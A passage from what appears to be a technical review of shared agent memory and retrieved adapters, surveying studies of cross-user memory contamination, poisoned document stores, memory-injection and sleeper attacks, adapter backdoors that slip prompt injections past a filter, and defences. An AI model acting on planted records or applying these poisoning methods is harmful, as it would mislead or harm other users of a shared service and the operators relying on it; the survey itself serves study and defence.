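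On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the team measured how often the agent chose both the right part of the page and the right action. Sharing raised this rate by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. For the model that gained most, the rate was 36.9% without long-term memory, 43.1% with the user's own memory and 47.2% with the shared pool, so most of the benefit of memory came without sharing. The test also favoured sharing, because it excluded anything the user's own agent had learned on the same website. On two other benchmarks, sharing added 1.25 to 2.46 points for personal services such as food delivery and 0.16 to 2.91 points for coding.

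Hu and colleagues also tried showing agents other users' preferences, labelled as hints with no authority, but the preferences still interfered. With every model, this version had a lower average success rate on personal services and a lower coding score than ShareMem. With Google's Gemma 4, the coding score fell to 50.1, compared with 56.2 when users shared nothing.

### Contamination without an attacker

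Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of interference in *No Attacker Needed*. In their opening example, a user asks a hospital agent to count last year's patients and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and stores the exchange. Another user then asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, and gets the count for the past 12 months. The first user's instruction is reasonable, but the agent keeps her definition without recording that it applies only to her.

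The team tested two agents, each with a different kind of shared state and both using GPT-4o. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and it stores earlier questions, background knowledge and code in a memory that users share. The team ran it on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second agent works in a simulated Slack workspace, where it has access to every user's past conversations with it.

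The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each sensible for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later tasks from a different user. They chose only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention. They ran each pair three times and counted the runs in which the convention changed the result.

They distinguish three types of contamination:

- Semantic contamination changes what the agent takes a request to mean, as with "last year".
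- Transformation contamination changes how it processes data. The agent might round costs to whole numbers because an earlier user wanted that.
- Procedural contamination changes its method. In the Slack workspace, an earlier user agreed that messages with links were usually automated and should not count. The agent then left them out when another user asked for a ranking of people by total messages.

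The table gives the share of contaminated runs before and after the team added a cleaning step.

| Shared state | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital memory, MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| Hospital memory, eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack conversation | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

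The team designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks that resembled them. The overall rates of 57% to 71% therefore measure how readily a shared agent misapplies a stored rule when a related task arrives, not how often that would happen in an ordinary office. Each of the three Slack figures is also based on only three conventions.

#### Cleaning text and code

In the cleaning step, a language model rewrites each exchange before it enters the shared store. It keeps the task, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences and conventions. If it can't separate the two safely, it stores nothing from that exchange, and later users lose whatever was useful in it.

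This nearly eliminated contamination in the Slack workspace, where the convention existed only as text. The hospital agent's records also contained code. The cleaner could delete the sentence that asked for rounded costs, but the rounding command stayed in the stored program, and the agent copied it for the next user.

Yang and colleagues think the hospital results differ because the agent relied more on old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and the average question involves 2.7 of them, so writing a new program is hard and the agent copies more of the stored one. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove from both collections. A tool could in principle find and delete a single rounding command, but a method of counting affects the structure of the whole program.

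On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers, which a user would have no obvious reason to doubt. On MIMIC-III, 41% of failures were missing answers, which a user can at least notice. They occurred partly because the altered code was more likely to break.

The team suggests recording which user and task each item came from, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old program. Writing new code would avoid the leftover commands but lose some of the benefit of storing a solution.

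### Poisoned document stores

The first well-known attacks on retrieved context targeted collections of documents. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues considered an attacker who can add text to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page that the system later copies. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI service. The planted text must be similar enough to a chosen question that the system retrieves it, and convincing enough that the model gives the attacker's answer.

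An attacker with no access to the embedding model planted five texts per target question in a collection of 2.7 million, and the system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. A large collection gives little protection because only the texts closest to the question compete with the planted ones. Paraphrasing and perplexity filters, which also did poorly on answer caches, did not stop the attack. Anyone who asks a target question can be harmed.

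*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to one document per question. This version succeeded on 86% to 91% of target questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO, depending on which of four small models generated the answers. As in the earlier study, the attack harms whoever asks a target question.

However, these rates come from much smaller collections. For Natural Questions, the researchers kept only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 false documents, so almost half of the collection was false. The false share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS MARCO, where the attack did worst. The datasets differ in other ways, so collection size may not explain the gap, but the results don't show that one document would work as well among millions. The researchers left testing defences to later work.

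### Harmful records written by the agent

If users share an agent's memory, an attacker can poison it with ordinary requests alone. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MINJA. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent to reason wrongly and save the result. When another user later asks something similar, the agent retrieves those records and repeats the mistake. In the hospital version, a user asks about one patient's prescription and the agent looks up a different patient's.

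The team tested a hospital agent, a shopping agent and a quiz agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended reasoning, and 76.8% of the victims' requests then led to the attacker's result. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for the hospital agent on MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests fell by an average of less than two percentage points for the hospital and shopping agents, and by ten points for the quiz agent. An operator who tracked only general quality could therefore miss the attack on the hospital and shopping agents.

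The attacker sent about a quarter of all requests in these tests, far more than one person could usually manage on a busy service. In a separate test on MIMIC-III, raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on eICU and the shopping site. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar to each other, so the harmful records face more competition there.

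The shopping agent saved a record only when the user was satisfied with the result. This gave little protection because the attacker was the user and judged their own requests.

The team also had GPT-4o screen requests. With instructions written for the hospital attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. The same general instruction caught 121 of 135 on eICU with only three false alarms, but only 53 on the shopping site.

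#### Memory systems that rewrite records

Later researchers have questioned how well MINJA would work outside the laboratory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the original tests as largely idealised. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that MINJA did worse against memory systems that select and summarise what they save, because a summary may lose part of the reasoning that the attack relies on. AgentPoison, an older attack that requires direct access to the memory, also did worse against these systems. However, *MemPoison* also presents a new attack designed to survive this rewriting, so summarising is not a dependable defence.

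Inspecting records one at a time can also miss attacks. The attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) uses several experiences that each look harmless and do damage only when the agent combines them. In *SkillPoison* (2026), the agent produces harmful guidance through its normal process of turning experiences into skills, without the attacker writing or editing any skill.

#### MemoryGraft

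An attacker can also reach an agent's memory through a document that the agent reads. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT. The agent processed a malicious file disguised as ordinary documentation and built a memory of 110 records of past tasks, ten of which contained recommendations for unsafe shortcuts. Across 12 ordinary questions, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 (47.9%) were unsafe, although unsafe records made up only 9% of the memory. The agent searched both by shared words and by embeddings, so a harmful record needed to rank highly in only one of the two searches.

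The experiment measured only what the agent fetched, not what it did next. The paper argues that the attack would harm later users because they would load the same memory, but the reported test had no second user. The attack also requires the agent to run code it finds in documentation, which a cautious operator would forbid.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign each record of a task it has actually completed, and that the system discard unsigned records. They did not test this defense. It could stop records that come from a malicious file, but probably not MINJA's, because in that attack the agent does carry out the attacker's requests and would sign the results.

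### Attacks that take effect in a later session

Many studies of agent memory involve only one user. In these studies, a third party puts harmful text in a web page or email, the user's agent reads it and stores something from it, and the stored content later harms the same user.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this a sleeper attack and built a benchmark of 1,896 cases for it. They compared harmful content that persists in the conversation history, in a memory that the agent searches, and in skills. They also compared three kinds of content. The first is an instruction to do something harmful later. The second also makes the agent ask the user for details it needs to do the harm. The third is a false fact, such as a wrong account number. The table gives average success rates across seven models. For comparison, it includes attacks that act within the original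 request.

| Planted content | Within the same request | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to ask for missing details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Skills were the most vulnerable overall, at 45.3%. Weighting the table's figures by the number of cases gives about 40% for conversation history and 35% for memory. But false facts did more damage in the conversation history. Results also varied widely between models. Planted instructions in skills succeeded in 92.6% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none with Llama 3.3 70B.

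In one simulated case, a user asked for nearby coffee shops. A skill containing unrelated planted text led the agent to ask for the identifier of a private code repository and a collaborator's name. The agent gave that person access to the repository and then listed the coffee shops. False facts may instead lead the agent to carry out the user's request on the wrong target. In a simulated online shop, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, and the agent used a product number that the attacker had supplied.

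Skills also stayed dangerous for longer. When the researchers placed up to 20 interactions between planting and harm, the success rate for false facts in conversation history fell from 62.7% to 40.7%, while the rate for skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. An attack that fails at first can succeed later. With Qwen3.5-Plus, 41.0% of the instructions that reached memory worked at the first opportunity, and 85.6% had worked after further opportunities in new sessions.

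Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, separate the two stages:

success rate = Pr(the agent stores the harmful item) × Pr(it acts on the item later, given that it stored it).

The benchmark CarryoverBench has 101 attack tasks. In 36 of them, the harmful item enters a memory file that the system loads in every session. In 30, it enters a list of scheduled jobs that the agent carries out without the user present. In the other 35, it takes effect immediately. The person harmed is again the same user.

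Success rates varied widely among the five models. The most vulnerable, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, acted on 83.3% of the scheduled attacks and 52.8% of the memory attacks. GPT-5.4 acted on one of the 30 scheduled attacks and three of the 36 memory attacks. But models that had stored a harmful item usually acted on it, and the rate did not steadily decline over five later rounds. The files stayed the same, so each round gave the model almost the same input. For memory attacks, every round also used the same request on a related subject. Xu and colleagues regard those rates as an upper bound because most of a real user's requests would be about other things.

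Neither benchmark shows what would happen if users shared a memory. Another user would be even less likely to recognise where a strange instruction came from, but their requests might not retrieve the harmful item, so these rates can't replace a cross-user test.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that success rates from different studies are hard to compare. For example, InjecMEM, one attack in their survey, succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the agent retrieved the planted record, but in only 35.6% of all cases.

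### What reduced success, and at what cost

Xu and colleagues tested three defences on three models. The first was a general warning in the agent's instructions to treat stored material with caution. It cut the success rate of scheduled attacks on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, from 40.0% to 3.3%, and it stopped all scheduled and memory attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Claude's score on ordinary tasks fell by 9.3 points, and the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.

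Under the second defence, agents were told they could inspect their stored files and remove anything suspicious, but they didn't remove or correct any entries. The third defence labelled stored text as untrusted whenever the model read it. This lowered the combined success rate from 66.7% to 48.5% for Qwen, from 24.2% to 12.1% for GLM-5 and from 16.7% to 3.0% for Claude, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

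Nearly all of these improvements came from agents storing fewer harmful items. Once an item was in the file, the warnings and labels rarely changed what the agent did. The main exception in the undefended tests was GLM-5, which often asked the user to confirm before sending information to an unfamiliar address. These requests prevented some attacks but also made GLM-5 less useful on ordinary tasks.

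Li and colleagues got the best average result from a separate monitoring model that examined incoming content and blocked unsafe changes to memory and skills. Across four models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%. Added instructions reduced the rate to 21.4%, and a filter that only checked incoming content reduced it to 19.8%.

*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark with the same name as the attack described earlier, warns that strict filters at storage time may also block unusual but harmless memories. Another approach, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning in related memories and treats disagreement as a warning sign. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), this can't work for memories that hold only facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

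#### Removing a harmful item and its copies

Deleting a harmful record may not undo its effects, because an agent may already have used it to write others. *EVOMAL* (2026) tested this with coding agents that save the tools they write. After the researchers planted harmful tools in the agents' tool library, agents copied the harmful code into new tools on 20.3% to 41.8% of relevant tasks, depending on the model. The study looked only at an agent's own later work, but in a library that several customers share, the copies could reach other users. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, adds that one customer's skill in such a library might gain access to another customer's data.

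Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents repeatedly learned new skills from their earlier work. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all.

A system can record which sources each memory came from and automatically delete the memories derived from a deleted source, but it may lose a lot of good material. In tests of one such system, LinEra, deleting 1% of a conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions. A score for answering questions from the remaining memories fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the agent had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

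## How systems choose trained adapters by similarity

A service can train on documents or notes instead of saving them, and store the result as an adapter, a small set of weights that it adds to a fixed model. A service with dozens or thousands of adapters has to choose which ones to use for each request. Several research systems do this by comparing embeddings with cosine similarity, as a semantic cache does.

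### From a request to an adapted model

An answer in a semantic cache has an obvious key, the question that produced it. An adapter has no such question, because it comes from training on a whole set of examples. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) got round this in *LoraRetriever* by making a key from the examples themselves. Their system works in four steps:

1. For each adapter, the system takes about a dozen of its training examples, computes an embedding for each and averages them. The average is the adapter's key.
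2. When a request arrives, the system computes its embedding with the same embedding model.
3. It ranks the adapters by the cosine similarity between their keys and the request, and retrieves the nearest few, three by default.
4. It adds one or more of them to the model, which writes a new answer.

The third step has no threshold, so this system never has a miss and retrieves three adapters even when none suits the request.

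In the last step, the simplest option is to use only the nearest adapter. The system can also run several and average their outputs, or average their weights first and run the result as a single adapter. These two kinds of averaging sound equivalent, but they aren't. For two adapters and an input x, averaging the outputs gives

½(B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x).

Averaging the matrices first gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂)x = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)x.

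The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ each combine half of one adapter with half of the other, and nobody trained those halves to work together. With three adapters, six of the nine products are mismatched.

A plain average also gives a poor match as much influence as a good one. Some systems therefore convert the similarities into weights with a softmax function. If adapter i has similarity sᵢ to the request, its weight is

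wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/β),

where β is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two adapters have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 and the temperature is 0.1. Then exp(9) is about 8,103 and exp(7) about 1,097, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The operator's choice of temperature can thus matter as much as the choice of threshold in a semantic cache.

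### Adapters that contributors upload

*Retrieval-Augmented Mixture of LoRA Experts for Uploadable Machine Learning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, describes a platform where many people train adapters on their own data and upload them to a common pool. The platform picks adapters from the pool for every user. It can use a new adapter immediately because it only needs to compute a key for it. An ordinary request can't create or change an adapter in this design, but any contributor can add one that strangers will receive.

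The team tested this with 48 adapters for tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and judging whether a review is positive. To imitate new uploads, they trained the embedding model on only 40% of the tasks. The adapter that matched the request's task ranked first in 63% of cases and was among the top three in 89%.

The table gives average scores for Meta's Llama 2 7B. In the last column, the researchers hid the matching adapter so that the system had to use others.

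| Use of the retrieved adapters | Matching adapter available | Matching adapter hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest one only | 51.2 | 43.0 |
| Three, with weights averaged | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| Three, with outputs averaged | 49.8 | 45.6 |
| Three, with outputs weighted by a trained router | 51.8 | 47.7 |

The model would have scored 55.4 with the matching adapter for every request. Choosing the nearest adapter instead gave the wrong one for 37% of requests, but lowered the score by only about four points. Many of the 48 tasks are similar, so an adapter for one can often work for another. A good average score therefore doesn't show that each request got the right adapter.

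The platform needs 10 to 20 training examples from each contributor to compute a key. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem when the data are private. The key represents those examples, not the adapter's weights, much as a semantic cache's key represents the question, not the answer.

Other designs rely at least partly on the adapters' weights. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) chooses adapters from their weights alone. The system finds the direction in which each adapter changes the model most, then shortlists the adapters whose directions align best with what the model is processing. A slower calculation that uses more of the weights picks one from the shortlist. The system repeats this selection for every token at every layer of the model, so a single answer can draw on many adapters, and an operator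 tracing a mistake might have no single adapter to examine. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates how each adapter would respond to the request and compares the estimated response with a stored prototype, or typical example.

### How much retrieval helps

*LORASPACE* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on the same benchmark of 48 tasks, again with Llama 2 7B. The model scored 4.24 with no adapter, 53.55 when the system retrieved adapters and averaged their outputs, and 57.54 with the matching adapter.

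The team reports the apparently huge improvement from retrieval as accuracy, but the score combines several measures. Most tasks count exact matches with the expected answer, while translation and turning data into text use BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text. Many of the exact-match tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right format would score far above 4.24. The model without an adapter probably lost most of its points by not answering in the expected form, and almost any of the adapters might have taught it that form.

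A better test of retrieval compares it with using every adapter at once. The team's own method, which represents all the adapters in one shared set of directions, scored 50.49 with the whole pool and 54.01 when it retrieved adapters first, so choosing by similarity added about 3.5 points. How the adapters are combined can matter more. Averaging the retrieved adapters' weights instead of their outputs lowered the score from 53.55 to 43.56, which Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues attribute to the mismatched products.

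Mixing adapters can also work better than always picking the matching one. The team's best version beat the matching adapter in five of the ten groups of tasks, including translation and commonsense questions. It did worse where the answer had to follow a precise format, because the other adapters had learned different formats.

### Adapters trained on the provider's own data

Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, use stored adapters as a faster substitute for test-time training. In test-time training, the system usually finds the data most similar to a prompt and trains on them before answering. They estimate that 100 training steps on a small model take about 15 seconds, which is too long for a chatbot.

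Their method, Test-Time Model Merging (TTMM), does the training in advance. The provider divides its data into clusters of similar documents and trains one adapter on each cluster. The adapter's key is the average embedding of those documents, scaled to length 1. When a prompt arrives, the system takes roughly 115 milliseconds to merge about ten adapters into one, using softmax weights. It adds up the adapters' products BA, which avoids multiplying one adapter's B by another's A.

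TTMM also drops adapters with very small weights. It subtracts a cutoff (0.01 in the main tests) from every weight, removes any adapter whose weight is no longer positive, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a third adapter with a similarity of 0.4 joined the two in the earlier example. The softmax would give it a weight of 0.006, so TTMM would drop it and use the other two with weights of 0.89 and 0.11.

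The researchers measured perplexity, where lower is better, on text that the adapters hadn't seen. They used Llama 3.2 1B with 100 adapters for each collection.

| Method | Wikipedia | Python code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 8.67 | 2.61 |
| One model trained on the whole collection | 7.85 | 2.58 |
| TTMM, ten adapters merged | 7.51 | 2.49 |
| Test-time training for each prompt | 7.56 | 2.44 |

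TTMM came close to test-time training on code and slightly beat it on Wikipedia. Weighting the adapters was essential on Wikipedia, where merging several equally was no better than using one. But predicting text better may not improve answers much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, TTMM raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.0%.

All users of such a service would share the stored adapters. A user's prompt determines how the system combines them for that prompt, but doesn't change them or add new ones. The same is true of *LiST* (2026), which searches for better mixing weights for each input but keeps the adapters fixed. Bertolissi and colleagues suggest that a provider could also add or remove adapters according to what data each user may access.

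*Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Adsul, Devarangadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design, which stores about 44,000 training examples separately instead of averaging them and retrieves the 100 nearest to a request. Each adapter's weight depends on how many of those 100 came from its training data and how close they are to the request. In the paper's example, an adapter for commonsense questions gets 60% of the weight and three related adapters share the rest. Again, requests affect only how the adapters are mixed.

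The team reports that merging adapters raised accuracy from 46% to 71% on a test of physical common sense and from 52% to 78% on a test of logical inference. But each question on these tests has two possible answers, so the individual adapters used for comparison did no better than guessing. Something probably went wrong with them, and the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much merging helps.

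### Documents stored as adapters

An adapter can also hold the contents of a particular document. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a separate adapter for each document. They have the model answer questions with the document in its prompt, then train the adapter until the model gives similar answers without the document. The document's embedding serves as the adapter's key.

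When a question arrives, the system finds the three or five adapters with the nearest keys and tries each one briefly. A small network then picks one based on its similarity to the question and how the model would begin its answer using it. If the model is still very uncertain about the first token with that adapter, the system switches the adapter off and uses the original model.

The team compared this with giving the model the retrieved text itself. The scores below are for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. They measure how many words the models' answers share with the correct answers. The two models have 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

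| What the model receives | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Three retrieved texts | 21.1 | 47.4 |
| Adapter chosen from three candidates | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Correct adapter | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| Correct text | 40.7 | 56.0 |

The adapters helped the small model slightly more than retrieved text did, perhaps because that model handles long prompts poorly. Retrieved text worked far better than the adapters for the larger model, so the main advantage of adapters is that the system doesn't have to reprocess long documents for every question.

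An unsuitable adapter can greatly reduce accuracy. On commonsense questions that required no document, the larger model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 72.4% when the system always used a retrieved adapter. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 37.3%, but recovered to 45.6% when the system could switch the adapter off.

A similarity search may also return an adapter that covers the right subject but lacks the necessary facts. *Mostly Reading* (2026) tested a bank of 120 adapters, each trained on one document, with 30 documents that had no adapter in the bank. Searching by the similarity of the adapters' weights found one from the right subject area in 26 of 30 cases. Yet on fill-in-the-blank questions about the new documents' facts, every borrowed adapter left the model's score within 0.03 of its score without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The borrowed adapters helped when the model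 could read the document, so they seem to have taught it how to answer such questions rather than the answers themselves.

In the design by Zheng and colleagues, adding a document creates an adapter, but asking a question doesn't. Whether one user can affect another therefore depends on who may add documents and who may retrieve the adapters. The tests used public stories and Wikipedia passages, not documents belonging to different users. If a company let its customers add documents to a shared bank, one customer's document could change the weights used to answer another customer's questions.

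### Adapters that change as data arrives

The stored adapters in all these designs don't change after training, but CaLLM keeps training its adapters as new data arrive. Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026) describe the system in *CaLLM*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists under the title *Route, Reuse, Repurpose*.

The data arrive in batches. CaLLM averages the embeddings of the prompts in a batch and measures the distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, from this average to each adapter's prototype. It then follows one of three rules:

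- If the nearest prototype is within a set distance, CaLLM reuses that adapter and trains it further on the batch.
- If no prototype is close enough and the pool has room, it creates a new adapter.
- If no prototype is close enough and the pool is full, it takes over the least-used adapter and trains that on the new data.

These rules resemble a hit, a miss and the removal of an old entry in a semantic cache. But a hit in CaLLM changes both the stored adapter and its key. If p is the old prototype and e is the embedding of the new batch, the new prototype is

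(p + e)/2.

The latest batch therefore always counts for half of the prototype, and the last three usually make up seven-eighths of it.

Whether two kinds of data share an adapter can depend on the order in which batches arrive. Suppose the pool has one adapter, with its prototype at 0 degrees, and uses CaLLM's default distance limit of 0.1, or about 26 degrees. If a batch at 30 degrees arrives next, it gets a new adapter. But if a batch at 20 degrees arrives before it, that batch reuses the existing adapter and moves the prototype to 10 degrees (assuming both embeddings have the same length). The batch at 30 degrees is then 20 degrees away, so it trains the same adapter.

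CaLLM averaged 0.41 out of 1 on a benchmark of eight very different tasks, compared with about 0.3 for the model without adapters and 0.39 for the best rival method. (The paper's text gives CaLLM's average as 0.44, but the eight task scores average 0.41.) Results varied a lot by task. Accuracy rose from 35% to 81% on science questions but fell from 62% to 43% on classifying the stance of Chinese texts. On a second benchmark of 19 dialogue tasks, none of the methods improved on the original model.

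The researchers also reduced the number of adapters in the pool, which forced tasks to share them. When tasks arrived one after another, later training did not lower scores on earlier tasks if there were eight adapters for eight tasks. It lowered them by an average of 0.19 with four adapters and 0.25 with two. One of the four had taken on unrelated tasks, including mathematics and stance classification. When small batches from all the tasks arrived in mixed order, however, four adapters scored slightly higher than eight (0.42 against 0.39) because related tasks ended up sharing adapters. Shared agent memory involves a similar trade-off between help and interference.

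An ordinary request can't change CaLLM's adapters, because training requires correct answers as well as prompts, and the system doesn't update its adapters or prototypes when it is only answering questions. If an operator built the training batches from users' conversations and corrections, users could change adapters that others receive. But the benchmarks measure interference between tasks, which is only indirect evidence of what would happen between users.

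#### Requests that produce a shared adapter

Requests can shape an adapter even when they don't include correct answers. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another model. In one experiment, the hypernetwork generated weight updates from the prompts in the first half of a benchmark. The researchers averaged these updates into one adapter and used it for every prompt in the second half. The adapter still carried useful information from the earlier prompts.

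This is close to a shared cache that builds its entries from requests, but the experiment used one adapter for everything, so it didn't need to choose by similarity. Its prompts also came from two halves of one benchmark, which makes them much more uniform than prompts from a group of strangers.

Some designs do train adapters on individual users' histories. *Personalized Pieces* (2024) sorts users into 50 groups by the similarity of their histories, then divides the adapters of the most active users in each group into pieces for others to reuse. A user's past activity can therefore affect what other people receive, but through a separate training step rather than as the immediate result of a request.

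Users' adapters have a lot in common, which is a practical reason to share them in this way. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) looked for patterns in one group of users' adapters and tested how well those patterns described other users' adapters. It found that 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of the other users' updates, measured by their squared values. Using 32 random directions accounted for 0.78%.

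### Research prototypes and deployed services

The systems described so far are research prototypes, and their published results come mainly from benchmarks. But companies do use large collections of adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes an unnamed company with hundreds of adapters behind products that millions of customers use, and notes that large cloud providers store and run adapters for their customers. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) studies an image-generation service in which 20.7% of requests used one adapter and 1.6% used several.

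People also share adapters directly. *LoRAShield* (2025) describes how users of Civitai, a website for image-generation models, upload adapters for others to download and combine. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues took some of their test adapters from the site. Three of these adapters, which Civitai later removed, reproduced real people's likenesses.

These examples show that adapters are in wide commercial use and that strangers share them, but not that any deployed service picks adapters by similarity to a request. A service can run thousands of adapters without choosing among them. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier systems built for this purpose run the one adapter that the user specifies.

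## Poisoned adapters and models that learn from user queries

An adapter can harm the people who receive it only if harmful behaviour gets into its weights. Researchers have separately studied whether an adapter can hide such behaviour, whether a model that learns from requests becomes less safe, and whether one person's inputs can spoil another's results when they share a model that adapts. Most of the evidence comes from small language models and image classifiers.

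### Backdoors in adapters

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in trained weights that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Lelle (2026) measured how much bad training data it takes to create one in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle trained an adapter for a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to tell prompt injections from harmless prompts, as a company might to protect a chatbot. Some of the training examples paired the trigger with the wrong label, so anyone who knew the trigger could get an injection past the filter.

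The clean training set had 546 examples. Ten or fewer poisoned examples had almost no effect, but with 15, the trigger got 31% of test injections past the filter on average. That rose to 73% with 20 poisoned examples and 92% with 23, which was about 4% of the data. The adapter's accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed around 95% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

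A larger version of the model, with 7 billion weights, needed fewer bad examples. Five gave a success rate of 58%. The backdoor also worked more often when the adapter had a higher rank, which is the number of columns in the matrix B. With 25 bad examples, it worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32.

The trigger was a citation of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. With 50 bad examples, citations of other RFCs set off the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations of other organisations' standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time. The model had apparently learned to react to "RFC" itself. A different model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned to react to the common word at the start of the trigger, and openings with that word set off the backdoor 90% of the time. The person who plants a backdoor may therefore not know exactly what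 will set it off, and a user who has never heard of it could do so by accident. A longer trigger made of ordinary words was less reliable, working 79% of the time with 25 examples, and other kinds of phrases did not set off that backdoor.

Adapters for image generators can carry hidden behaviour too. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports very high success rates for four kinds of attack on five adapters. In one kind, the backdoor is usually triggered by ordinary users whose prompts happen to contain words the attacker chose.

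However, a backdoor that works on one model may fail on another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reran published attacks under uniform conditions. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on older models but were less effective on newer ones. Earlier work had found that backdoors transferred almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but they did not transfer at all in models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

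Lelle's attacker trains the adapter and publishes it for others to download. A contributor to an upload platform like the one Zhao and colleagues designed could do the same.

### Finding and suppressing backdoors

Someone who receives an adapter usually doesn't know the trigger. Lelle's behavioural check puts each of 21 test phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter lets them through. If r(p) is that rate for phrase p, the check computes two scores, the mean of r(p) over all phrases and

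gap = max r(p) − mean r(p).

A large gap between the most successful phrase and the average means that one phrase works far better than the rest. A high average suggests that the backdoor has spread to related phrases. In a clean adapter, the most successful phrase got 2% of injections through. In an adapter trained with 20 bad examples, the most successful phrase got 53% through and the average phrase 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points.

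Both scores perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. They still did when Lelle left the exact trigger out of the test phrases, because those phrases included other RFC citations. Without any RFC citations, the check caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the score. The adapters it missed were trained on 15 to 19 bad examples, and their backdoors were unreliable anyway. But the gap score failed completely on the trigger made of ordinary words when no test phrase resembled it.

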